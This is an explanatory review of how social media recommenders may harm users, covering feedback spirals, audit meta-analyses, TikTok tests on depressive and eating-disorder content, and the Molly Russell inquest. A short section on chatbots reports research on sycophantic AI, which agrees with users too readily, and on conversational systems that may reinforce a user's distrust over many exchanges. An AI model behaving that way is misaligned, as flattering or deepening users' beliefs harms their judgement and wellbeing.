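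The combined score rose by 15 points among people who read only praise, fell by 53 among those who read only criticism, and fell by 25 in the mixed group. At the end, readers of criticism rated supplements 0.32 standard deviations lower than readers of the space articles did, a smaller difference than their own before-and-after change suggests. A reaction-time test of automatic associations showed no significant change.

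Mixing the articles roughly halved the fall, but that doesn't isolate displacement, because the mixed group also read half as much criticism. Adding half the rise from praise to half the fall from criticism predicts a drop of about 19 points, not far from the 25 observed. On these figures, a one-sided set of articles had about the effect expected from adding up the effects of its articles. Because of a technical error, the mixed group always read a critical article the day before each assessment, which may have made their drop larger. Researchers assigned the reading, so the study can't show what happens when a feed responds to the reader.

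### Drift and spirals

A feed can become more extreme without narrowing any further. Dieting might stay at 30% of someone's feed while the videos move from salads to week-long fasts. Costello and colleagues describe spirals from fitness to starvation, from stress memes to self-harm tips, and from pranks to choking challenges. These examples illustrate a pattern but don't show how common it is. Their guide received funding from an endowment of the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group.

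Drift can also be good for people. A beginner who watches guitar lessons should want the songs to get harder.

When a feed drifts, the user often changes too. The communication researcher Michael Slater called this kind of process a reinforcing spiral. People choose media that suit their interests and views, the media strengthen those interests and views, and these then shape what people choose next. Valkenburg and Peter give the example of teenagers whose violent media use makes them more aggressive, which then draws them to more violent media.

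A spiral can level off. Suppose a bad week adds 4 percentage points to the dieting share of someone's feed, and their response to each added point adds another half point in the next round. The additions are 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, and the total approaches 8 points. If each point adds 0.9 of a point instead, the total approaches 40. If each adds a full point or more, the share grows until something else stops it. Long (2023) argues that the reinforcing spirals model can also explain why attitudes often stay stable, since people keep choosing media that maintain what they already think.

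A recommender could strengthen this loop because the user no longer has to choose anything deliberately. Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, interviewed 27 people aged 14 to 19 in the UK about screenshots from their TikTok and Instagram feeds. Participants described pausing on a few videos that matched a low mood and then getting many more. They believed the platforms also treated curiosity, disagreement and attempts to support others as interest. The loops could also help, since comforting content could strengthen a sense of belonging. But some participants said posts linked to an old difficulty kept appearing after they had moved on.

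### Why checking each item isn't enough

Firullo calls the harm from repeated recommendations "algorithmic traumatization". She describes the items as "individually okay" but "jointly harmful". A video about a healthy smoothie or strengthening your abs breaks no rule, but a person with an eating disorder who is shown such videos one after another may get worse.

Content moderation, which means removing or restricting items that break a platform's rules, usually judges one item at a time. When harm grows with the square of views, as in one row of the earlier table, a moderator who examined any of the videos alone would correctly rate its harm at 1 unit. The same video does 163 units of harm when it is the 82nd that someone sees, but the moderator can't tell that from the video itself.

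Limiting how often a theme repeats in one person's feed targets the sequence directly. Stricter rules don't solve the problem, because a ban on smoothie videos would take them away from the nine people who see only two, while the recommender could give the tenth person the next most similar thing.

Firullo and her colleagues at Cornell were still investigating these ideas when she gave the interview, so her account is a hypothesis. The young people in the UK study gave a similar account, saying that repeated patterns mattered more than individual posts. Interviews can show how people understand their feeds, but they can't establish that the feeds changed their mental health. Winstone and colleagues also didn't systematically record participants' mental health histories, so they couldn't compare vulnerable users with others.

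### When a feed shows nothing harmful

Facebook (2021) asked what happens when users' preferences drift towards recommended items that could damage their long-term wellbeing. Three Meta employees and three other researchers studied a harder case in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024). In their mathematical model, moderation works perfectly, so the platform never recommends a harmful item. Harmful items exist only off the platform, like a fake news site that users can find for themselves.

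In each round, the user either accepts a recommendation or ignores the recommendations and picks from everything available, including the harmful items. Every item has a score for how much it appeals to this user. The harmful items' share of the total score gives the chance that an independent pick is harmful:

Chance of a harmful choice = (1 − chance of accepting a recommendation) × harmful share of the user's interests

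Suppose engineers want to reduce harm and change the system's goal from clicks alone to:

Chance of a click − λ × chance of a harmful choice

Here λ (lambda) is the weight given to harm. If the user's tastes are fixed, so is the harmful share, and the platform can reduce harm only by getting more of its recommendations accepted. A system that maximises clicks already does that. Chee and colleagues prove that the usual feed of the items most likely to be clicked therefore remains optimal however large λ is, and adding a harm penalty would not change it.

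The result no longer holds once tastes respond to what people consume. In the model, each item pulls the user's tastes slightly towards itself, while their original tastes pull them back. Acceptable items can therefore shift a user's tastes towards similar harmful ones. In a made-up example, users accept 80% of recommendations from a feed of varied exercise videos, and 20% of what they choose outside the feed is harmful. The chance of a harmful choice is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. A feed of more extreme but permitted workouts has an 85% acceptance rate but raises the harmful share of outside choices to 40%, so the chance is 0.15 × 0.4, or 6%. The second feed gets more clicks and leads to more harm, yet an audit of either feed would find no harmful items.

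The system can still perform badly if it repeatedly waits for the user's tastes to settle and then chooses the best feed for those tastes. It still treats the current tastes as fixed at each step, so the harm penalty again makes no difference. Chee and colleagues prove that the result can fall short of the best policy by any amount, with the problem becoming severe when avoiding harm is the main priority. Their alternative calculates how a change in recommendations would change the user's tastes and uses this to choose the feed.

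They tested it in a simulation with 100 users and 100 popular films in each of five genres. Real film ratings supplied the starting tastes. A film counted as harmful if the parental guide on the film website IMDb rated it "severe" for sex, violence, profanity, drugs or frightening scenes. These are the average results for science fiction:

| How the system chooses recommendations | Recommendation accepted | Harmful film chosen |
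|---|---|---|
| Anticipates changes in taste | 81.2% | 3.7% |
| Repeatedly updates to current tastes | 74.2% | 5.5% |
| Uses original tastes only | 74.9% | 5.4% |
| Picks at random | 38.5% | 12.9% |

Anticipating changes in taste reduced harmful choices by about a third compared with the two simpler ways of matching tastes, and users also accepted more recommendations. The advantage varied by genre. For fantasy films, repeated updating led to equally few harmful choices and slightly more accepted recommendations.

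Random recommendations did worst in every genre, because users look for something else when they dislike what they are offered. In this simulation, preference matching therefore protected users compared with no matching, even when it ignored changes in taste.

The film viewers were simulated, and the researchers chose how strongly each film shifts a viewer's tastes. Someone who tires of a theme would behave differently. The model also assumes that every item is either harmful or harmless and that the platform knows which. It proves that an apparently clean feed can increase harm, but it doesn't measure how often real feeds do.

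### Could chatbots have the same problem?

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that safety tests for conversational AI can miss harms that build up over many exchanges. They imagine someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply might be sympathetic and reasonable, but together the conversations might make it harder for the person to consider other explanations.

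Li and colleagues suggest that the feedback loop could be tighter with a chatbot than with a social media feed. A feed mostly selects from existing posts, but a chatbot can write a new answer to fit what the user has just said. It can infer fears and beliefs from the user's words and, if it has memory, carry them into later sessions. It may also advise on work, relationships and shopping, so something it infers in one area could affect its advice in another. They present this as a hypothesis and say that repeated use isn't necessarily harmful.

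The early studies they cite had mixed results. One found that AI companions reduced loneliness for a while after use. In another, three weeks of interaction with sycophantic AI, which agrees with users too readily, affected where people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions. A four-week experiment found no significant effects from the types of chatbot and conversation it assigned. Participants who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers hadn't randomised the amount of use, so loneliness or distress could have led to heavier use.

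## How often do recommenders serve harmful content?

To find out how common these models' feedback loops are on real platforms, researchers have to count what recommenders serve. Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022), in *Systematic review*, summarised the research on YouTube in words. Their work inspired a broader meta-analysis by Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues, *8%–10% of algorithmic recommendations are 'bad', but…* (2024), which pooled the results of earlier studies to produce a numerical estimate. The team searched the literature up to March 2023 and found 33 studies that reported how often a recommender served potentially harmful material. Many of these studies tested several topics or starting points, so together they supplied 151 audits.

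On average, 10.1% of the recommendations in an audit were potentially harmful, and the median was 5.9%. A few extreme results raise the mean, which falls to 8.9% without the top three. The highest result, 94.9%, came from a 2016 study of videos unsafe for children, in which the researchers had started from unsafe videos. Seven audits found nothing harmful.

Some auditors also counted beneficial content, such as videos that debunk a conspiracy theory, and found that it made up about a quarter of the recommendations they saw. The amount of beneficial content a recommender served wasn't correlated with the amount of harmful content, so Hilbert and colleagues suggest that platforms could reduce harmful content without losing beneficial content.

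### What counted as "bad"

Hilbert's team calls an item "bad" if it is potentially harmful, whether or not the user likes it. They chose the word to remind readers how crude the category is. The seven researchers met weekly to decide how to translate each study's results into this category.

| Type of risk | Audits | An example of what the team coded as "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 67 | Search results that promote a conspiracy theory |
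| Political radicalisation | 38 | Channels further to the right than the starting channel |
| Harm to children | 20 | Videos for adults, after starting on a children's channel |
| Bias and discrimination | 14 | A job advert that reaches more men than women |
| Mental health | 12 | Videos related to "incels", an often misogynistic community of men who call themselves involuntarily celibate |

These percentages don't all measure the same thing, so their average is hard to interpret. For conspiracy theories, 10% means that one item in ten promoted a theory. For job adverts, it can mean that the audience was 60% male instead of 50%. One Facebook study's percentage is the share of content that the ranking filtered out, and one Twitter study's is the increase in conspiracy "junk news" over the chronological feed.

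Most of the audits also didn't examine a social media feed. Search results were the subject of 44, and another 29 used recommendations from a platform's data interface. One of the included studies found that these recommendations were not personalised on YouTube. Only 19 audits covered a news feed. YouTube was the subject of 86 audits, TikTok of 13 and Instagram of one. TikTok and Instagram are at the centre of many worries about teenagers, but together they make up less than a tenth of the evidence.

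A fixed category also ignores that one person may want to avoid what another enjoys. For this reason, Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, used warnings that audiences attach to films and fan fiction. Films with a warning for blood or kidnapping had lower average ratings than films without one, but films with a warning for alcohol abuse or a sad ending had slightly higher ratings.

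### Similar rates can mean very different harm

Hilbert and colleagues found no significant difference in the rate of harmful recommendations between four groups: misinformation, political content, discrimination, and mental health combined with children's safety (p = 0.4). If the four groups had the same true rate, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 40% of the time. The result therefore isn't good evidence that the rates differ, but it doesn't show that they are equal.

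The evidence on mental health is especially limited. All 12 audits come from two studies. One counted incel videos on YouTube, and the other, by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested what TikTok showed to new accounts. To convert the TikTok results into percentages, Hilbert's team had to rely on an average viewing time of 3.7 seconds per video, which the group supplied by email. If mental-health audits vary as much as the whole set does without its three highest results, the average of the 12 is uncertain by about 6 percentage points in either direction. That range is probably too narrow, because it treats the 12 audits as independent even though they come from only two studies.

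Even equal rates wouldn't mean equal harm, as the team's comparison with food shows. Their rough figures put salmonella in 7.5% of food samples and listeria in 7% to 12%. Salmonella infects about 1.35 million Americans a year and kills 420 of them, or one in 3,200. Listeria infects only about 1,600 but kills 260, or one in six. Videos that mislead people about a minor illness and videos that encourage self-harm could likewise be equally common in feeds but differ greatly in how many people they hurt and how badly.

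Hilbert and colleagues also point out that 8% to 10% is close to the level of mould, insects and similar defects that US regulators tolerate in food, which is typically about 7% of a sample. They use the comparison to argue for a public agency to oversee recommenders. But the regulators' handbook covers defects that they don't consider a health hazard, so the similar percentages don't imply similar danger.

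### Do harmful items lead to more harmful items?

The meta-analysis also compared recommendations by the type of content each account started from. If recommenders lead people into increasingly harmful content, accounts that start from harmful content should get more harmful recommendations.

| Starting point | Mean share of harmful recommendations | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10.5% | 8.5% |
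| Neutral | 8.1% | 5.6% |
| Good | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Good, without four audits of children's content | 3.3% | 1.5% |

The differences were not significant when all these audits were included. The four audits in the last row came from one study, in which automated accounts started on a children's YouTube channel and let YouTube choose the next videos, while the researchers recorded how often the accounts ended up on videos for adults. Hilbert and colleagues removed these audits because they doubted that a children's channel on the main YouTube site, rather than the separate YouTube Kids app, was a good enough starting point. The gap between 10.5% and 3.3% was then significant.

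They made this choice after seeing the results, and the finding depends on it. A path from children's videos to adult ones could be what a parent worries about, but "adult" here meant only that a video wasn't for children, so many of the videos may have been harmless.

The evidence for good spirals is firmer. Good starting points led to good recommendations 37.5% of the time, while harmful ones did so 14.6% of the time. This difference was significant with or without the four audits.

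"Spiral" is a strong word for either pattern. If 10.5% of the recommendations after a harmful item are harmful, a user who picks the next item at random will leave harmful content almost nine times out of ten. If that chance stayed the same at each step, a run of harmful items would last 1.12 items on average. For runs to average ten items, 90% of the recommendations after a harmful item would have to be harmful. The average could still hide spirals among a few users. A recommender that learns from a person's history may raise the odds with each harmful item they watch, and these audits combine accounts at every stage of that process.

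### Artificial accounts and real users

Hilbert's team expects its estimate to be higher than a random sample of recommendations would give, because researchers tend to study topics where they expect to find harm. The artificial accounts that tested TikTok for the Center for Countering Digital Hate went through 3,848 videos in four hours. They skipped most within seconds, but liked every video about body image, mental health, self-harm or eating disorders and stayed on it for at least ten seconds, which few people would do so consistently. However, new accounts could understate the problem, because they lack the years of history that a platform may hold on a real user.

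Averaging across audits also distorts the estimate, because each audit gets equal weight regardless of how many people behave like its test account. Suppose one account imitates a teenager who seeks out self-harm videos, and 40% of its recommendations are harmful, while another imitates an ordinary user and gets 2%. The average of the two audits is 21%, but if only 1% of real users resemble the first account, the average across users is about 2.4%. Users like the teenager would still get 40%.

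*TikTok and Eating Disorders* (2026), a review of the research, describes data from real users in which TikTok showed people with eating disorders disproportionate amounts of dieting and pro-eating-disorder content.

Platforms could measure exposure across their whole user base. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* notes that only the companies know enough about their users to draw a representative sample. *Evaluating recommender systems in relation to the dissemination of illegal and harmful content*, a report for the British regulator Ofcom by Howard, Neudert and colleagues (2023), explains one measure they could use, the "violative view rate". This is the estimated share of views that go to content that breaks the platform's rules. The rate reflects what people watch, but it would miss permitted videos that are harmful only in combination.

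Outside researchers may also get better data. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025, *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines*).

### Why results go out of date

In early 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues repeated tests of TikTok from more than three years before (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). They ran pairs of accounts that differed in one respect, such as whether an account followed creators, and measured how far the two feeds diverged. Watching a video for longer influenced the feed most, whereas in the earlier tests following a creator had. Two accounts that behaved identically also got less similar feeds than before, with average hashtag similarity down from 35% to 10%.

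TikTok's recommender may have changed, but several problems make the comparison with the earlier tests less reliable. The team requested its accounts' data under European privacy law and received nearly complete viewing histories, but most accounts had no record of their likes and follows. The recommender may never have received those signals from the web version of TikTok that the accounts used. TikTok banned five accounts during the tests and 15 afterwards. The team also had to replace some of the original topics, since one earlier test had focused on a sports event that was long over.

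Earlier researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether YouTube favours mainstream or extreme content. In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) argue that differences in method are one reason. They gave some YouTube accounts a history of 32 fringe videos and others a history of 32 mainstream ones, then started each account from either a fringe or a mainstream video. The starting video affected the recommendations much more than the history did.

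The 8% to 10% estimate is best treated as a historical baseline, because all but two of the 33 studies date from 2018 to 2023 and platforms have changed their rankings many times since. No later meta-analysis seems to have updated or directly disputed it. The 2025 review by Panigutti and her co-authors sorts audits by their purpose and doesn't pool their results. *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (2025) still cites the estimate as the share of recommendations that "pose detectable risks to users", without mentioning how old or varied the underlying audits are.

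Howard and colleagues question whether a general figure is useful, because recommenders differ so much. They see little value in asking whether recommenders cause harm overall, and suggest asking instead whether a specific design choice raises or lowers the risk to users of a specific service.

### From exposure to harm

A complete record of everyone's feed still wouldn't show how much harm the feeds did. A recommendation causes harm only if the user watches the item, is harmed by it, and would not have been harmed otherwise. The last condition is the hardest to check. People who already feel low may choose sadder videos, so exposure and low mood would go together even if the videos had no effect. A user might also have found a harmful video through search if the feed had left it out.

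Hilbert and colleagues estimate that an average user might receive about seven "bad" video recommendations a day, and they compare this with the roughly six cigarettes an average smoker smokes. The comparison could give the impression that they measured harm, which they don't claim to have done. Their estimate applies a rate from audits of risky topics to everybody's viewing. Also, every cigarette contains substances that cause cancer, but a user may ignore a "bad" recommendation, or watch a conspiracy video to laugh at it.

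In internal Facebook research that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed, one in five teenagers said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves, and 37% said it made them feel better. Both answers matter as reports of experience, but they don't settle what effect Instagram had, because teenagers can't observe how they would have felt without it.

A field experiment provides that missing comparison, but only for the outcomes it measures. For example, a platform's own randomised test may show that a new ranking serves fewer harmful items without showing whether users are better off.

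## Do feeds worsen low mood and self-harm risk?

Researchers know far more about how feeds serve depressive content than about how it affects viewers. "Depressive content" also covers three kinds of material that platforms and regulators treat differently.

Sad content shows people crying, grieving or talking about their depression. Content that promotes hopelessness presents suffering as deserved, inescapable or romantic. Content that encourages self-harm or suicide includes dares, instructions and announced plans. TikTok's rules ban encouragement, instructions and plans, but allow people to talk about sadness. Content that promotes hopelessness is often borderline, meaning it comes close to breaking a platform's rules without breaking them.

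TikTok told Amnesty International that it limits repetition of permitted videos by breaking up clusters of content that "may be fine if seen occasionally" (*Driven into the Darkness*, 2023). Amnesty's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) quotes a later TikTok policy that applies this to content about sadness, grief, loneliness and hopelessness.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to protect children from content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and the regulator Ofcom also counts content that promotes depression and despair as harmful to children. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to find and reduce risks to children. Australia requires platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. The eSafety Commissioner's *Recommender Systems* (2026) suggests that platforms design their ranking to account for the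 diversity of content.

### How quickly a feed fills with sadness

For its 2023 audit, Amnesty International and its technical partners set up 40 automated TikTok accounts registered as 13-year-olds, half in the United States and half in Kenya. TikTok disabled nine of the Kenyan accounts. The remaining 31 accounts each ran for about an hour a day for ten days. They watched a video twice if its description contained a term from a set list, skipped everything else, and never liked, searched or followed.

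For the US accounts that rewatched only mental-health videos, such videos peaked at 40% to 55% of the feed between the fifth and eighth days. Some accounts first peaked after 500 or 600 videos, and others after 1,500 to 2,000. For accounts with wider interests, mental-health videos stayed below 10% of the feed.

These figures count hashtags and other terms, and many of the tagged videos were harmless. Reviewers therefore watched 540 videos from four of the accounts. They judged 17% of the videos from the first day potentially harmful, and 44% of those from the tenth. The table groups Amnesty International's nine categories into the kinds described above.

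| What the reviewers found | Videos | Share of the 540 |
|---|---|---|
| Sad: people's own experience of depression or self-harm, visible distress, dramatic accounts of suffering | 113 | 21% |
| Hopeless: misery as deserved or inescapable, or despair made glamorous or trivial | 27 | 5% |
| Encouragement, instructions or plans for self-harm or suicide | 5 | 1% |
| False information about mental health | 2 | 0.4% |
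| None of these | 393 | 73% |

About three-quarters of the "potentially harmful" videos were sad. Amnesty International included people's accounts of their own depression even when they didn't romanticise it, because a stream of them could hurt somebody who was already unwell. The 44% therefore includes videos that didn't encourage self-harm. But the 540 videos came from about four hours of viewing, and content that TikTok bans outright appeared roughly once every 50 minutes.

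For accounts that rewatched both mental-health videos and general ones, such as comedy and pets, mental-health content made up less than 1% of the feed in the United States and at most 1.4% in Kenya. Amnesty International thinks this is probably because its list of general terms was three times as long as its mental-health list and matched far more videos. A teenager who watches sad videos in between football and comedy may therefore never see a feed like the ones in the headlines. A depressed teenager who no longer enjoys football or comedy might behave more like the accounts that rewatched only mental-health videos.

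#### The French follow-up

In July and August 2025, an Amnesty International researcher manually ran three accounts, again registered as 13-year-olds but this time in France, for three to four hours each. All three feeds contained sad videos within five minutes, before the researcher had shown any preference. After the researcher had spent 15 to 20 minutes rewatching videos about sadness or mental health, the feeds contained almost nothing else. Two accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and all three did within three hours.

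The team then copied parts of one account's viewing history onto new automated accounts and recorded what TikTok recommended next. When sad videos that the original account had rewatched made up 4.9% of the copied history, almost 13% of the new recommendations were sad videos. When they made up 7.6%, the share of sad recommendations rose to 16%. Viewing self-harm content also led TikTok to recommend more of it, but the effect was weaker.

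The jump from 4.9% to 13% overstates how far TikTok went beyond the account's interests. The 4.9% is a share of all the videos in the history, including those the account skipped, so sad videos made up a larger share of its viewing time. The study also used only 12 automated accounts. The sad and self-harm videos had fewer views and comments than the harmless ones, which suggests that TikTok was matching preferences more than promoting popular videos to everyone.

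In 2023, TikTok responded to Amnesty International by pointing to its rules, a keyword filter, parental controls and a button that resets the feed. Amnesty says that when it asked in March 2025 what had changed, TikTok listed mostly measures that already existed. TikTok didn't comment on the French findings before publication.

#### Does asking for help change the feed?

Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (*Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, 2026) tested whether TikTok distinguishes someone in distress from someone looking for help. In January 2026 they ran 30 new US accounts for a week and collected 8,727 recommended videos. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely" and the other half for phrases such as "depression help". A language model then assessed each video and set how long the account would watch it.

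| Behaviour after the search | Mental-health share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Watched mental-health videos for an extra 25 seconds | about 45% |
| Watched every video for 6 to 8 seconds | 16% to 20% |
| Skipped mental-health videos after about 7 seconds | 11% to 13% |

The type of search hardly affected these shares. But among accounts that kept watching, those that had searched for help got more supportive than potentially harmful videos, while those that had expressed distress in their searches got more potentially harmful ones. Both groups still received some content about suicide or self-harm.

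Skipping worked fairly well, with a sharp drop by the second day. Jamie and colleagues conclude that one search has a lasting effect on the feed even if the user never engages again. Their design can't establish this because every account began with a search, so it's unclear how much of the remaining 11% to 13% a new user would have seen without searching.

The labels are also rough. The two largest groups of "potentially harmful" videos were forced cheerfulness and self-diagnosis. When a person checked 100 of the videos, the language model scored about 65% on a measure that penalises both missed harmful videos and false alarms.

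In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) built a program that learns by trial and error which actions steer TikTok's feed towards a chosen topic or mood. Steering towards sad videos on any topic made no clear difference, but steering towards sad videos about mental health produced about twice as much negative mental-health content as a control run. TikTok's recommender seems to pick up a topic more easily than a mood, which may help explain why the feed mixes videos about recovery with videos about giving up, since they share a topic.

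### What the Molly Russell inquest found

Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old, died in November 2017. Her inquest concluded in September 2022 that she had died from self-harm while depressed and affected by what she had seen online.

That October, the coroner, Andrew Walker, wrote in his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* that the platforms' algorithms led to "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which Molly had not requested. Some of the material romanticised self-harm, some discouraged her from talking to people who might have helped, and some presented suicide as the inevitable result of an illness with no recovery. Walker found it likely that this material worsened her mental health and contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

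That is a serious finding, but it doesn't establish how large the contribution was. Walker also didn't say how much of the material the platforms had recommended and how much Molly had found herself. The inquest examined one death, so it can't show how often such material has this effect.

News reports from the inquest said that roughly 13% of some 16,000 Instagram posts from her last six months, about 2,100 posts or 11 a day, related to suicide, depression or self-harm. Amnesty International says she viewed the 16,000 posts, and compares the 13% with the higher shares in its own audits. But the campaign group Good Law Project reports that the inquest heard of 16,300 posts she had saved, shared or liked. If that is right, the 13% measures what she responded to, and the share in her feed could have been higher or lower.

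A spokesperson for Instagram's owner, Meta, told the inquest that the content was "nuanced and complicated" and that people with suicidal thoughts should be able to express themselves online.

### Does low mood come first?

People who feel low may look for sad material, which may itself lower mood. Kelly and Sharot (2024) tested both effects in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, though with ordinary web pages rather than feeds.

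Researchers collected browsing histories from 287 people and then from another 447, and scored the text of each page for negative words. People who read more negative pages reported more symptoms of poor mental health, but the correlation was only about 0.13, so the pages' negativity accounted for less than 2% of the variation in symptoms. Lower mood before a session was associated with more negative browsing, which was in turn associated with lower mood afterwards.

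To test causation, the researchers randomly assigned 102 people to read either two very negative pages or two neutral ones. The negative pages lowered mood, and the assigned pages explained about 15% of the variation in mood left after accounting for starting mood, age and gender. (The average moods printed in the article show the opposite effect, apparently because the two groups' figures were swapped by mistake.) Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes, and the group that had read negative pages chose pages that were 0.44 standard deviations more negative than the other group's.

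The first half of this experiment is good evidence that negative material can lower mood for a few minutes. The second half is weaker evidence that lower mood made people keep reading, because those who had just read about something grim may have continued out of curiosity about the subject.

In another test, labels showing whether a page tends to make people feel better or worse led users to choose fewer negative pages. Kelly and Sharot warn against relying on such labels alone, because an upsetting page about smoking and cancer might save a life.

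The audits show how feeds respond to users, and the browsing study shows how users respond to negative material. Together they cover the two halves of a reinforcing spiral between mood and feed, but they involve different people and different material, and they span much shorter periods than a depressive illness. To test the whole spiral, researchers would need to measure the same people's symptoms repeatedly, record what their feeds served, and ideally change the feeds of a randomly chosen subset.

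Feeds can also be slow to adjust when a user's mood changes. Luis, a 21-year-old student in Manila with bipolar disorder, told Amnesty International that about 80% of his TikTok feed related to mental health when he felt low. He said the content stayed sad after his mood had lifted, "so that messes me up".

### Why the average effects are small

Surveys of social media use and wellbeing don't show the clear effect we would expect if feeds severely harmed most users. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid randomly chosen Facebook users to leave the platform for four weeks, which raised their wellbeing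 by only about 0.09 standard deviations. Some experiments that changed the ranking of people's feeds found no change in average wellbeing. A 2024 notice by the Swiss research project MEDIATICINO, *Web browsing reflects and shapes mood*, describes the evidence that the internet and social media add to mental health problems as "inconsistent".

These results are strong evidence against the idea that social media makes most people depressed, but they are much weaker evidence about depressive content, because a survey that asks about hours of use counts an hour of cooking videos the same as an hour of suicidal ones. The averages also combine people who respond in opposite ways, as Beyens and colleagues found among adolescents.

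Some viewers benefit from content that auditors count as potentially harmful. A video of someone describing their depression can make a lonely viewer feel understood, and young people told Winstone's team in interviews that comforting posts could give them a sense of belonging. Amnesty International acknowledges that reactions differ greatly from person to person and can change with a person's state of mind. Removing all sad content would therefore deprive many people of something useful, including those who can't get professional help.

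Many young people want less of what upsets them. In a 2024 poll of 1,000 people aged 13 to 25 in France, commissioned by Amnesty International's French branch, 69% had tried to avoid toxic content on social media, but only one in five said they had succeeded. Automated accounts can immediately skip every unwelcome video, which is much harder for a person the video has already upset.

### Which conditions for harm does the evidence support?

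Of the four conditions that can make a narrowed feed more harmful, vulnerability matching has the best support here. TikTok's feed shows people more of what they linger on, and people in a low mood seem to seek out negative material, so the feed probably shows more of it to people who already feel low. This is an inference from separate studies. Confirming it directly would require comparing the feeds of people with and without depression, as researchers have done for eating disorders.

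Mental-health videos clearly displace other content on accounts that watch nothing else. When Amnesty International's researchers ran a Kenyan account by hand in 2023, 72% of its videos after the first 20 minutes concerned mental health struggles. None of the mental-health videos in that year's hand-run tests came from a professional or a recognised organisation. Jamie's team did find supportive videos in 2026, so the feed doesn't always displace them. The evidence that losing other content does harm is much weaker. Walker thought the loss mattered in Molly Russell's case, where he described a limited view of her condition "without any counterbalance of normality".

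A dose effect, in which more exposure does more harm, is plausible but untested. Kelly and Sharot showed that two negative pages can lower mood, but not whether the eightieth page does more damage than the second. A direct test with suicidal content would be unethical.

The evidence on drift is mixed. In the French tests run by hand, suicidal content increased in the third and fourth hours. In the 2023 audit, some accounts switched halfway through to rewatching only videos tagged with terms associated with severe depression and self-harm. But in the United States, their feeds then contained less mental-health content, apparently because TikTok was recommending so few videos with those tags (under 1% for four of the five accounts, both before and after the switch). Those feeds did not become more extreme on their own, but the test could have missed some drift because many of the most extreme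 videos had no hashtags or description for the accounts to recognise.

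## Do feeds push dieting content at people prone to eating disorders?

Researchers have compared the real feeds of people with and without eating disorders, a comparison that is still missing for depression. Eating disorders include anorexia nervosa, in which people eat dangerously little, as well as bulimia and binge eating disorder. TikTok and Instagram both restrict content that openly promotes these illnesses, but allow ordinary videos about diets, workouts and looks.

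### What TikTok delivered

*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) used data donated by 42 people with eating disorders, about three-quarters of whom had anorexia, and 49 healthy people. TikTok had delivered 1.03 million videos to them over one month. The team used hashtags to identify four categories of video: appearance, dieting, exercise, and "toxic" videos that encourage eating disorders. The newsletter article *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders* quotes the main results.

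| Type of video | Extra delivery to users with eating disorders | As a multiple of delivery to healthy users |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | +146% | 2.5 |
| Dieting | +335% | 4.4 |
| Exercise | +142% | 2.4 |
| Toxic | +4,343% | 44 |

The 44-fold gap in the last row could still amount to fairly few videos. In *Blurring the Boundaries*, Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026) counted videos promoting eating disorders in the feeds of 42 people who had one, possibly the same 42. On average, they received 39 in a month, out of 5,871 videos of all kinds. If the 44-fold gap applied to these counts, the average healthy user would have received about one.

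Exposure also varied widely among the ill users. Half of them received 13 or fewer of these videos, while for one person they made up 20% of the feed. Without that person, the average share would fall from 1.2% to about 0.7%. The relative gap is smaller for dieting videos than for toxic ones, but dieting videos are probably much more common, so they may account for more of the extra exposure.

The two groups in the 2024 study used TikTok for about the same amount of time, so heavier use can't explain the difference between their feeds. Those with eating disorders found it harder to stop using TikTok, and they compared their appearance with other people's on the app more often. The gap in how often they did this was 0.86 standard deviations, which would put the average person with an eating disorder above about 80% of the healthy group.

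*Social Media, Eating Disorders, and Self-Harm Risk*, a survey of nearly 2,700 people by the American charity NEDA, points to the same conclusion. People who said social media had triggered eating disorder thoughts or behaviour spent about as much time online as those who said it hadn't, but they were twice as likely to find body-focused content hard to avoid. The survey relies on people's own accounts of what they saw, so it is weaker evidence than the donated records.

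### Did users ask for these videos?

What people explicitly asked for does not seem to fully explain what TikTok showed them. Likes, the clearest requests in the donated data, differed far less between the groups than deliveries did. *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a review with the same lead author as the 2024 study, reports that people with eating disorders were only slightly more likely to engage actively with dieting videos but much more likely to receive them. It suggests that the feed responds mainly to passive signals such as watch time. This fits the tests by Mosnar and colleagues, in which watching a video for longer influenced TikTok's feed most.

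Small differences in behaviour can also compound. If each update of the feed multiplied the number of dieting videos by 1.2, eight updates would multiply it by 4.3, close to the gap in the table. TikTok's feed could therefore follow likes closely even though the gap in likes is small.

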